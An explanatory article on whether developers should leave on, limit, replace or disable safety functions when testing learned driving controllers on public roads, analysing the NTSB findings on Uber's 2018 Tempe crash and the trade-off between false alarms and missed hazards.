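# Testing learned controllers on live systems: limiting versus disabling their safety functions

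## Why developers limit or switch off safety functions during testing

A learned controller is software that chooses a system's actions and whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning rather than hand-written rules. One example is the software that drives a self-driving car. Developers eventually test it on a live system, one operating in the real world, where the controller's errors can harm people or property outside the test. Most live systems also have safety functions, which act automatically to prevent or reduce harm. For example, automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car without the driver when it predicts a collision. AEB protects the public, but it can also interrupt the behaviour that developers want to observe. Developers therefore sometimes limit a safety function, give its job to a human, or switch it off during a test.

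In a self-driving car, the controller is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building an ADS. A modular ADS divides the work into steps: perception software identifies objects, localisation software estimates where the car is, planning software picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end ADS replaces some or all of these steps with a learned mapping from sensor readings to driving commands. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is usually a separate product from the carmaker, with its own sensors. The ADS may also have its own emergency braking, so a test car can carry several safety functions from different companies, and the developer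 has to decide whether to leave each one on, limit it or switch it off.

### What developers want from real roads

Dangerous situations are rare and varied. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the main difficulty of self-driving to this combination. Developers had driven millions of test miles on public roads and still faced seemingly endless improbable, safety-critical scenarios. Relying on mileage alone is slow. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated driving system kills no more often than human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence.

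Ordinary driving is also poor training data for emergencies. Thalapanane, Senthil Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRAVERSE* that developers typically collect data in safe, normal conditions, which biases the controller towards safe driving and leaves it unprepared for accidents. Because drivers can't reasonably be asked to have real accidents, they had volunteers drive through simulated ones in virtual reality. Dangerous moments on a live road are therefore valuable to developers, and those are exactly when safety functions act.

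Other people also react to what the car does. A pedestrian who sees it slow down may step out, and the car must then respond. Engineers call a test closed-loop when the controller's actions affect what it senses next. Replaying a recording is not a closed-loop test, because the recorded pedestrian does the same thing whatever the car does. A simulator can run a closed-loop test, but the result is only as realistic as its model of pedestrians.

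Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they divide testing between simulation and physical tests. The interviewees favoured simulation for hazardous scenarios and for testing large numbers of scenarios, and two stressed that physical testing is costly, slow and potentially dangerous. They still used public roads to expose the complete system to situations and interactions that simulation may not represent well enough. One also noted that pure software simulation cannot reveal hardware failures or delays. Seven of the nine came through the researchers' existing contacts, so the findings show what some companies do but may not represent the industry.

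The difference between simulated and real runs is known as the reality gap. If a simulator is easier than real driving, it hides failures that will occur on the road. Flaws in the simulator can also produce failures that the real car would never have, and engineers waste time on them. Of the 235 studies of the gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. That gives little basis for trusting simulation alone, because a simulator can produce convincing camera images and still wrongly predict whether the car will hit someone.

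Physical experiments help, but the ones that are easy to run are small in scale. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a modular and an end-to-end driving system on a scaled-down vehicle indoors, and compared pure software simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual elements, and fully real driving. Pure simulation and a set-up that put the physical vehicle in a largely virtual world both simplified critical aspects of motion and sensing. A mixed-reality set-up made perception more realistic without giving up safety or control. Results from an indoor model car may not carry over to a full-size car in traffic, so there is still a case for some testing on real roads, although it exposes other road users to the failures that developers are looking for.

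### What an intervention costs the test

Suppose a test car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a pedestrian, and its AEB brakes when the predicted impact is 1.5 seconds away. The car is then 30 metres from her. With hard braking on a dry road, say 9 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 9), or about 22 metres, to stop (ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect). It therefore stops about 8 metres short of her, without hitting her.

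Without the AEB, the controller might have braked 0.3 seconds later, with 24 metres left, and the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian. If it had braked 0.6 seconds later, with 18 metres left, the car would have hit her at nearly 9 m/s (about 20 mph). Or it might never have braked. In all three cases, the log would show the AEB braking 1.5 seconds before the predicted impact. The developers learn from this that the controller had not braked by then, and the practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed do count interventions among their measures of performance. But the developers cannot tell whether the controller was about to brake or had not detected the pedestrian, which is probably what they most wanted to know.

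The intervention also changes everything that happens afterwards. The pedestrian and the driver behind both react to the hard braking, so from then on the test car records how people respond to the AEB.

Safety functions can also raise false alarms, which are alerts or interventions triggered by a hazard that does not exist. For example, the AEB may brake sharply because it classifies a steel plate in the road as an obstacle. This spoils the run even if the controller was driving well, and it creates a hazard for vehicles following behind.

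The last difficulty is that two systems may try to operate the same brakes. Uber's self-driving unit met this problem when it fitted its own ADS to Volvo XC90 cars that already had Volvo's AEB. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated after one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The other reason was that the car's brake module could not prioritize between the AEB and the ADS if both sent it braking commands.

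### Four choices for each function

A developer can leave a safety function on, limit it, replace it or disable it. Uber's cars provide an example of each.

Leaving the function on preserves its protection but results in truncated logs and any false alarms it produces. It may also take engineering work. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, Volvo's AEB stayed active while the ADS drove. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that, to make this possible, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances. The two companies had thus solved a real incompatibility within nine months of the crash.

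Tempering keeps the function but limits when, how fast or how strongly it acts, through a delay, a threshold or a cap. The industry has no standard term for this. Before the crash, Uber's ADS held back its planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres during that delay, most of the stopping distance in the example above.

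Replacing a function means giving its job to another safeguard. This is usually the safety driver (the investigators' term is "vehicle operator"), a trained person in the test vehicle who must take over when the ADS fails. Uber made this person its main safeguard in emergencies, although the NTSB summarized the research as showing that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

Disabling a safety function means switching it off for the duration of the test. In Uber's cars, Volvo's automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning switched off automatically whenever the automated driving system was in control, and switched back on when a human drove.

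In practice, it is hard to tell replacing a safety function from disabling it, because a developer who switches one off can nearly always point to something else that is supposed to cover for it. It is more useful to compare what the old function could do with what its substitute can do. When the NTSB made this comparison for Uber, it found that the ADS's own collision avoidance was in some respects weaker than the Volvo systems it had displaced, and concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without replacing its full capabilities.

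Developers make these choices separately for each function, so a single vehicle can combine them. On the night of the crash, the airbags and seat-belt pretensioners in Uber's car were on, the ADS's own emergency braking was limited, the safety driver served as the replacement, and Volvo's AEB was off. Whether "the safety system" was on therefore has no single answer. The choices also affect one another. For example, a one-second hold is much less dangerous if a separate AEB can brake during it. The NTSB similarly wrote that the consequences of removing one layer depend on what other layers exist and how capable they are.

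### Safe exploration

Machine-learning researchers call a more general form of this problem safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. The paper starts from the premise that any agent that learns by acting must sometimes explore, by taking actions that do not look best on present information but that teach it something about its environment. Such actions are risky because the agent does not yet understand their consequences. Safe exploration is the problem of ensuring that the long-term value of what the agent learns outweighs the harm done by exploring.

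The simplest exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. One common method picks an action at random from time to time. More sophisticated methods, which follow a consistent plan over a longer period, could be worse, since a consistent bad plan may do more damage than an occasional random action.

Amodei and colleagues observe that real projects often get by with a hard-coded override. In their example, a robot helicopter learns to fly, and a fixed collision-avoidance routine takes over whenever it comes too close to the ground. This is equivalent to leaving the AEB on. Such an override works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubt that it can work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, which can fail in too many ways to list.

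They also discuss alternatives, several of which developers of self-driving cars would recognise:

- The agent can do more of its exploring in simulation, although some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.
- It can explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, like a quadcopter high enough above the ground for a human or another program to rescue it.
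- It can take only those actions from which a trusted controller could still recover, so that a dive is acceptable as long as there is time to pull out.
- It can check risky actions with a human, but there may be too many of them, or they may come too fast for a human to judge.

Exploring inside a recoverable region is the most attractive of these for this problem, because the safety function rarely needs to act and so rarely spoils the data. Test tracks offer cars something like such a region, but city streets at 45 mph don't, because pedestrians are only a second or two away.

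Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, apply the idea to companies that test on public roads. This stretches it somewhat, because Amodei and colleagues had in mind an agent that tries out actions to learn, whereas a self-driving company may send cars out to collect data and train new models on it afterwards. Raji and Dobbe's definition covers both, because it includes harm that arises while a developer accumulates training examples. Under this definition, the company does the exploring. Tesla did so by taking data from its customers' cars, and Uber by hiring test drivers to log thousands of miles. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies put pedestrians and other drivers at risk to obtain the data.

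Raji and Dobbe examine two fatal crashes, Uber's in Tempe and that of a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. They argue that the products were effectively in public beta-testing and "were *expected* to fail", so the important question was whether adequate safeguards were in place. In their view, press coverage was wrong to concentrate on what the software had failed to recognise. The NTSB similarly regards errors in developmental driving systems as a normal part of development that companies must anticipate and guard against.

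Raji and Dobbe object to a purely technical framing because both cars had the safeguards it calls for. The Tesla driver was able to stop the system, which the literature calls "safe interruptibility", but he relied on the automation too much to do so. Uber's managers could review how their safety drivers behaved, but rarely did. Defining an accident as a departure from the designer's intentions helps little with either failure. It also leaves out people who had no part in those intentions, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to study errors in ordinary engineering practice, check their categories against real cases, and give affected communities a meaningful way to dissent, instead of leaving safety requirements for public spaces to a small group of developers and entrepreneurs.

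Raji and Dobbe's argument is persuasive on the whole, but their account of the Uber case needs correcting. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and attributed them to the company's inadequate safety culture, which Raji and Dobbe wrongly report as the official cause. They also conclude that the technical working of the safety features was not a primary cause in either crash, without mentioning that Uber had disabled Volvo's AEB. That decision had a technical rationale and effect, but it arguably still supports their wider point, because the two companies themselves judged the remaining safeguards sufficient, and Arizona at the time did not require developers even to apply before testing on its roads.

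## The 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was not at a crosswalk, and the road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and Uber's automated driving system (ADS) had been in control for the previous 19 minutes. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

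The NTSB reconstructed the crash from video and from data that Uber supplied. Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the NTSB group that studied the automation, so much of the technical detail comes from the companies. However, investigators compared the speeds and movements in Uber's data with those in Volvo's separate recorders, and the two matched.

### From first detection to impact

Uber's ADS predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history. The system used typical goals for different classes. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep driving along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

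According to the NTSB's timeline, after radar first detected Herzberg, the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
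| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Each time the system reclassified her, except the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same classification long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

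The system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had not included crossing the road among the goals the system assigned to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained the drivers for this with motorised dummies.

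At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, she was in the car's lane and the plan no longer worked. The system first registered an emergency at this point, 4.4 seconds after the radar had detected her from about 107 metres away. The car was already slowing slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The ADS then held back its response for one second. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown, though the data do not show whether the slowdown began. The safety driver, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

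### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo's AEB and forward collision warning were off during the crash because the car disabled them whenever the ADS took control. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to automate this. As described earlier, the companies' reasons were the shared radar frequencies and a brake module that could not rank competing commands. US regulations did not require cars to have either function, so disabling them did not violate any federal safety standard.

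These reasons concern compatibility between two products. They have nothing to do with how often Volvo's system braked for no reason, or how hard.

### How Uber limited its own braking

Uber made a separate decision about the ADS, which had emergency braking of its own. The company tempered this braking with three rules:

- **A delay.** The system held back its planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency (the action suppression described earlier), and it did not alert the safety driver when the second began.
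- **Caps on force and jerk.** The ADS could brake at no more than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, although the police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. It also had a limit of 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up.
- **No hard braking merely to soften an impact.** If the system could not avoid a collision within those caps, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

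Uber said it used the delay because it was worried about false alarms, and its crash record gives some reason to take that worry seriously. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed sudden braking, so they may have had other causes.

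Together, Uber's rules left the ADS with in effect no emergency braking for a real hazard that stayed in the car's path. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. After the one-second delay, the ADS would brake hard only if braking within those limits could avoid the collision. But a car that has spent another second approaching an obstacle normally needs to brake harder than before, so the ADS would brake hard after the delay only if the situation had eased, for example because a pedestrian had moved out of the way.

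Removing the delay alone would have changed little in Tempe. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS could not have avoided the collision within its caps, so the rule against braking to soften an impact would still have applied. Mainly, the alert would have sounded a second earlier.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the caps affected the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left. Even if the ADS had started to brake immediately, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. A jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, would have reduced this to between 20 and 25 mph. At the full 0.92 g, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so it might just have avoided her if brakes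 acted instantly, but they take time to build force.

The jerk limit and the rule against softening an impact therefore deserve at least as much attention as the one-second delay, which is much better known. All three would have mattered far less if the system had correctly predicted Herzberg's path a second or two earlier.

### How press accounts merged the two decisions

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, stated that Volvo's functions were disabled under computer control but gave no reason. In a separate paragraph, it stated that Uber's emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A footnote defined such a manoeuvre, in Uber's self-driving system, as a deceleration of more than 6.5 m/s², so the stated reason applied to Uber's own braking.

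Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (a Bloomberg story, 2018) and Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) instead gave erratic behaviour as the reason for disabling Volvo's AEB. The mistake was easy to make because the NTSB's sentence did not name the system it was about.

The mistake matters because the two problems need different remedies. Uber could fix the incompatibility with new radar frequencies and a rule for the brakes. To deal with false alarms, it had to improve the ADS's perception or accept more unnecessary braking. Anyone who thinks Uber switched off Volvo's AEB to prevent erratic braking would also conclude that Volvo's system was prone to false alarms, but the NTSB reported no evidence of that.

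The preliminary account differs from the final one in other ways. It said that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, not 1.2, and did not mention the one-second delay. It also said that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The NTSB later found that the system gave no alert when the delay began but sounded one when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late to be useful, so the earlier statement was close to the truth in practice.

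### Reports of pressure for a smooth ride

Business Insider, citing employees and documents, reported that Uber turned off emergency braking features partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a ride originally planned for around April 2018. Its sources also said that the developers had not allowed the car to brake hard in an emergency, even for a person or an animal. Former workers mentioned in Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) suggested that the project's leaders feared the unit might be closed if the car braked erratically during the ride.

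Khosrowshahi told staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but he was answering questions about infighting and dysfunction in the self-driving unit, so the remark does not confirm the claim about the ride. That claim concerns "emergency braking features" in general, which could mean Uber's own limits, the decision to switch off Volvo's AEB, or both.

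The NTSB did not establish any of this. Its 19 findings include nothing about a demonstration or pressure for comfort, and the only reason it gives for the delay is the one Uber stated. The two explanations are compatible, because a false alarm that makes the car brake hard would spoil a demonstration and endanger the driver behind. A written analysis of how Uber weighed false alarms against the risk of not braking would help to distinguish them. The NTSB found that Uber had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no adequate way of assessing risk, so Uber may never have written one.

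### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated how its AEB, sold as City Safety, would have responded. Its engineers used the video to create 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing.

The simulated warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the AEB started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

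The simulation assumed that Volvo's sensors worked ideally, detecting Herzberg and recognising that she was on a collision course as soon as she was fully within range of the radar and in view of the camera, 50 metres away. This was the most doubtful assumption, because she was wearing dark clothing at night and walking beside a bicycle, and Uber's system, with much more elaborate sensors, never classified her correctly.

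In the recordings from Uber's forward cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, half a second later than assumed in the simulation. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much more than the dashboard camera had recorded. Even with the later sighting, the AEB would still have had time to brake at 1.4 seconds, but it would not have braked if it had failed to recognise her. The simulation therefore shows that Volvo's braking was quick and strong enough if its sensors recognised her, but not how likely they were to do so.

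The results are also hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB gives for City Safety. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the AEB would have started to brake. The system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, which seems to imply an impact speed of more than 10 mph in the three variations where the car hit her. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

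Track tests provide some independent support, because they used real sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, travelling at the same speed, and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph, which is below the speed in Tempe.

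The NTSB concluded that Volvo's functions "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Judging by the Thatcham test, the AEB would probably have reduced the impact speed considerably, even if the car had still hit Herzberg. That could have mattered, because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 15 mph than at 39 mph.

### What Uber changed

Uber had made the following technical changes by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018:

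| Feature | At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's AEB and collision warning | Off while the ADS drove | On |
| Radar | Same frequencies as Volvo's | Uber's radars on a different frequency |
| Competing brake commands | No way to rank them | Priority depends on the circumstances |
| Delay in an emergency | One second | None |
| Hard braking to soften an impact | No | Yes |
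| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Tracking history after a change of class | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |

Uber first cut the delay to less than a second, tested the effect, and then eliminated it. A developer worried about false alarms can reduce any such delay step by step while measuring how often the car brakes without cause.

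Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result, and that the car was not braking hard for imaginary emergencies any more often than before. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary. The NTSB published no counts to support the statement, which applied only to speeds of up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car's stopping distance at 25 mph is less than a third of its stopping distance at 45 mph, so its software can wait longer before deciding whether a hazard is real. Uber had also changed its path prediction and other software. The NTSB recorded the company's answer as covering all the changes together, so it doesn't show what removing the delay did on its own.

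Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started controlled braking more than four seconds before it. The simulated car avoided her without emergency braking. This is plausible, but the crash had prompted many of the software changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

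### The NTSB's findings on braking

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the distracted safety driver's failure to monitor the road. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the company's failure to guard against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works), Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

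The NTSB addressed Volvo's AEB and Uber's limits on braking in separate findings about risk, not among these causes and factors. It concluded that removing Volvo's layer of redundancy without fully replacing it had made testing on public roads more dangerous, and that keeping Volvo's functions on after the crash had reduced the risk.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action, as the one-second delay did, may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where developers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and it criticised that design in its formal finding. The ADS also had little backup. Volvo's AEB was off, and Uber had removed the second person from the car about five months earlier, leaving one driver, who was distracted.

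The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* agrees with the NTSB that supervision was the main failure. It argues that all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, so the technical causes were secondary to how Uber chose and managed its safety drivers. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it is less helpful for designing a test, because safety drivers will sometimes be inattentive however well a company manages them. An AEB that stays on can still brake when they are.

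In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, went further than his colleagues and wrote that, in hindsight, Volvo's system was better able to detect a pedestrian in that night's circumstances. The evidence does not quite support this. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas Volvo's simulated sensors, working ideally, detected her at about 2.5 seconds. Volvo's advantage was that its system would have been allowed to brake hard once it recognised her.

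## False alarms against missed hazards: thresholds, delays and force limits

Uber limited its emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. Any safety function that acts on uncertain information has the same problem. A system that brakes on weak evidence will often brake for nothing, but requiring stronger evidence means it will sometimes brake too late or not at all. Developers choose between these errors when they set thresholds, delays and force limits, even if they think of some of them as comfort settings.

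Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, describe a simplified AEB that shows where the settings come in. It works in four steps:

1. It detects road users up to 200 metres ahead.
2. It predicts where the car and each road user will be over the next five seconds, based on their current position, speed, acceleration and rate of turn.
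3. It checks whether the car will collide with anyone, and ignores a predicted collision unless it persists for more than 0.3 seconds.
4. It calculates the time to collision, meaning the time left before the predicted impact. Below 1.6 seconds it brakes moderately, and below 0.6 seconds it brakes as hard as it can.

The 0.3 seconds is a delay, 1.6 and 0.6 seconds are thresholds, and the moderate braking is a limit on force.

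### The threshold rule

Suppose a safety function estimates that a hazard is real with probability p. Let C_false be the cost of a needless intervention, and C_miss the harm that an intervention would have prevented. If the function intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

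which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a hazard is 999 times as bad as intervening needlessly, the threshold for braking is a 0.1% probability of a hazard. The function should then brake even when there is very probably no hazard.

C_miss includes harm that braking would reduce as well as harm it would prevent. Uber's rule did not allow the car to brake hard just to soften an impact. This in effect set C_miss to zero whenever the car could no longer avoid a collision, which is hard to justify because a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

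The harm done by a false alarm or a missed hazard depends on the situation. Braking hard for no reason is more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty road, and failing to brake is worse when the obstacle is a pedestrian than when it is a traffic cone. A fixed time-to-collision threshold ignores most of these differences. It works as a crude substitute for p, because a prediction about the next second is less likely to be wrong than a prediction about the next five.

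During a test, developers may also count a run spoiled by a needless intervention as part of C_false. If this increases C_false tenfold in the example above, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The higher threshold gives developers more data but puts most of the extra risk on other road users.

### How rarity affects false alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even a safety function with few false alarms per mile may act mostly on false alarms. Suppose a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles, and its automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects 95% of them and raises one false alarm every 1,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, the AEB brakes for an average of 0.95 real emergencies and 100 false alarms, so about 0.9% of its activations (0.95 / 100.95) respond to real emergencies.

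Even if the automatic emergency braking system detected every emergency, only 1% of its activations would be for real emergencies. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one every 105,000 miles.

Even if only 0.9% of the AEB's activations are correct, the threshold rule makes them worthwhile on average when a missed emergency is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless intervention. That seems likely if the emergency is a pedestrian in front of a fast car and most needless interventions only startle people. But the low share explains why developers are tempted to switch such a function off. The test team would find that more than 99% of its activations were needless and that it interrupted about 100 ordinary runs for each emergency it caught.

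### Deciding which activations were false

Measured false-alarm rates depend on which interventions count as unnecessary. Betschinske and Peters found three definitions in the literature. An intervention may count as necessary if the driver would have wanted it, if the situation was dangerous by some objective measure, or if a collision would otherwise have happened.

They used the third definition and ran their simplified AEB on drone recordings of real traffic. For each activation, they calculated where the car would have gone if it had kept to its recorded path without braking. They counted the activation as true if the car would have hit the other road user, and as false otherwise. After they excluded incomplete and suspect recordings, 168 of the remaining 204 activations (82%) were false.

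Three automotive engineers also judged the activations from overhead replays, and all three gave the same overall answer in only 73% of cases. For 15 of the activations that the rule classified as false, at least one engineer was neutral or disagreed, and in all 15 the car had passed close to another road user. Many passengers would want a car to brake in that situation, even though no collision would have followed. Eighteen of the activations classified as true were doubtful cases in which the driver could have avoided the collision by braking very slightly harder or accelerating slightly less.

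The rule is intentionally strict so that dangerous false alarms are not counted as correct interventions. Betschinske and Peters recommend using it alongside human judgement for now. A developer who quotes a false-alarm rate should at least state which definition it uses.

The false-alarm rate also depends on where the car drives, so a low rate on motorways is weak evidence of a low rate on city streets. The simplified AEB never activated in about 36,000 km of motorway driving, but it activated 169 times in 602 km at intersections, about once every 3.6 km. A commercial system would presumably do much better, since Betschinske and Peters built theirs to be simple.

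Test cars are well suited to measuring these rates. Volkswagen told US regulators that deciding whether an activation was justified usually requires camera footage, which most production cars cannot store. Developers of self-driving cars routinely record it.

### What a delay gains and loses

A persistence check makes a safety function wait and act only if it still detects the hazard. This removes brief false alarms, such as a reflection that appears for a few frames. In the example above, if 90% of false alarms disappeared during the wait and no real emergencies did, the share of activations caused by real emergencies would rise from 0.9% to about 9%. The check doesn't remove lasting errors, such as a steel plate that the system keeps mistaking for an obstacle.

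The wait shortens the distance left for braking, and how much this matters depends on how far away the collision is when the wait starts. If the system first predicts a collision four seconds ahead, a car travelling at 43 mph (19.2 m/s) has 77 metres left and can stop by braking steadily at 2.4 m/s². After a one-second wait, it needs 3.2 m/s², which is still moderate. If the collision is only 22 metres away, the car needs 8.4 m/s² straight away. After a wait of 0.3 seconds, it needs 11.4 m/s², which is more than the 9 m/s² or so that police measured on the road in Tempe.

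Betschinske and Peters' persistence check can start as soon as the AEB predicts a collision, up to five seconds ahead, so it often finishes before the car would brake anyway. Uber's one-second wait began only after the system had decided it faced an emergency. The same delay is therefore much safer when used to check an early prediction than when it postpones an urgent response.

A persistence check can also fail when the system detects a real hazard only intermittently. If the check requires consecutive detections, one missed frame resets the count. Missed frames are most likely with objects that are hard for the software to recognise, and developers most need a backup for those objects.

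### How a comfort limit can act like a delay

The following simplified calculation refines the earlier rough estimate for Tempe. It is not an NTSB reconstruction. The car is travelling at 43 mph, 22 metres from a pedestrian, and can brake at no more than 7 m/s². The calculation ignores brake response time.

With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking builds up so slowly that the car reaches the pedestrian after 1.22 seconds, before it is braking at its maximum. By then it has slowed by 2.5 × 1.22², or about 3.7 m/s, and it hits her at 15.5 m/s (35 mph).

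With a limit of 20 m/s³, the car reaches 7 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. By then it has covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.0 m/s. Over the remaining 15.4 metres it slows to √(18.0² − 2 × 7 × 15.4), or about 10.4 m/s (23 mph).

| Start of braking | Jerk limit | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | 20 m/s³ | 43 mph |
| After 0.5 seconds | 20 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Immediately | 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
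| Immediately | 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Immediately | None | 18 mph |

Lowering the jerk limit from 20 to 5 m/s³ therefore does as much harm here as waiting half a second to brake. In either case, the car hits the pedestrian with more than twice the energy. A car whose braking builds up steadily to its maximum loses as much speed as one that waits for half the build-up time and then brakes fully. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is equivalent to a delay of 0.7 seconds.

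A team that reviews only its deliberate delays could easily overlook the effect of a jerk limit, because it looks like a setting for passenger comfort. It would be better to compare all the limits by how much each one increases the speed at impact.

### Is false braking dangerous?

The case for limiting automatic emergency braking (AEB) depends on how dangerous needless braking is. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cited the risk of rear-end crashes as its reason for including false-alarm tests in its May 2024 AEB rule.

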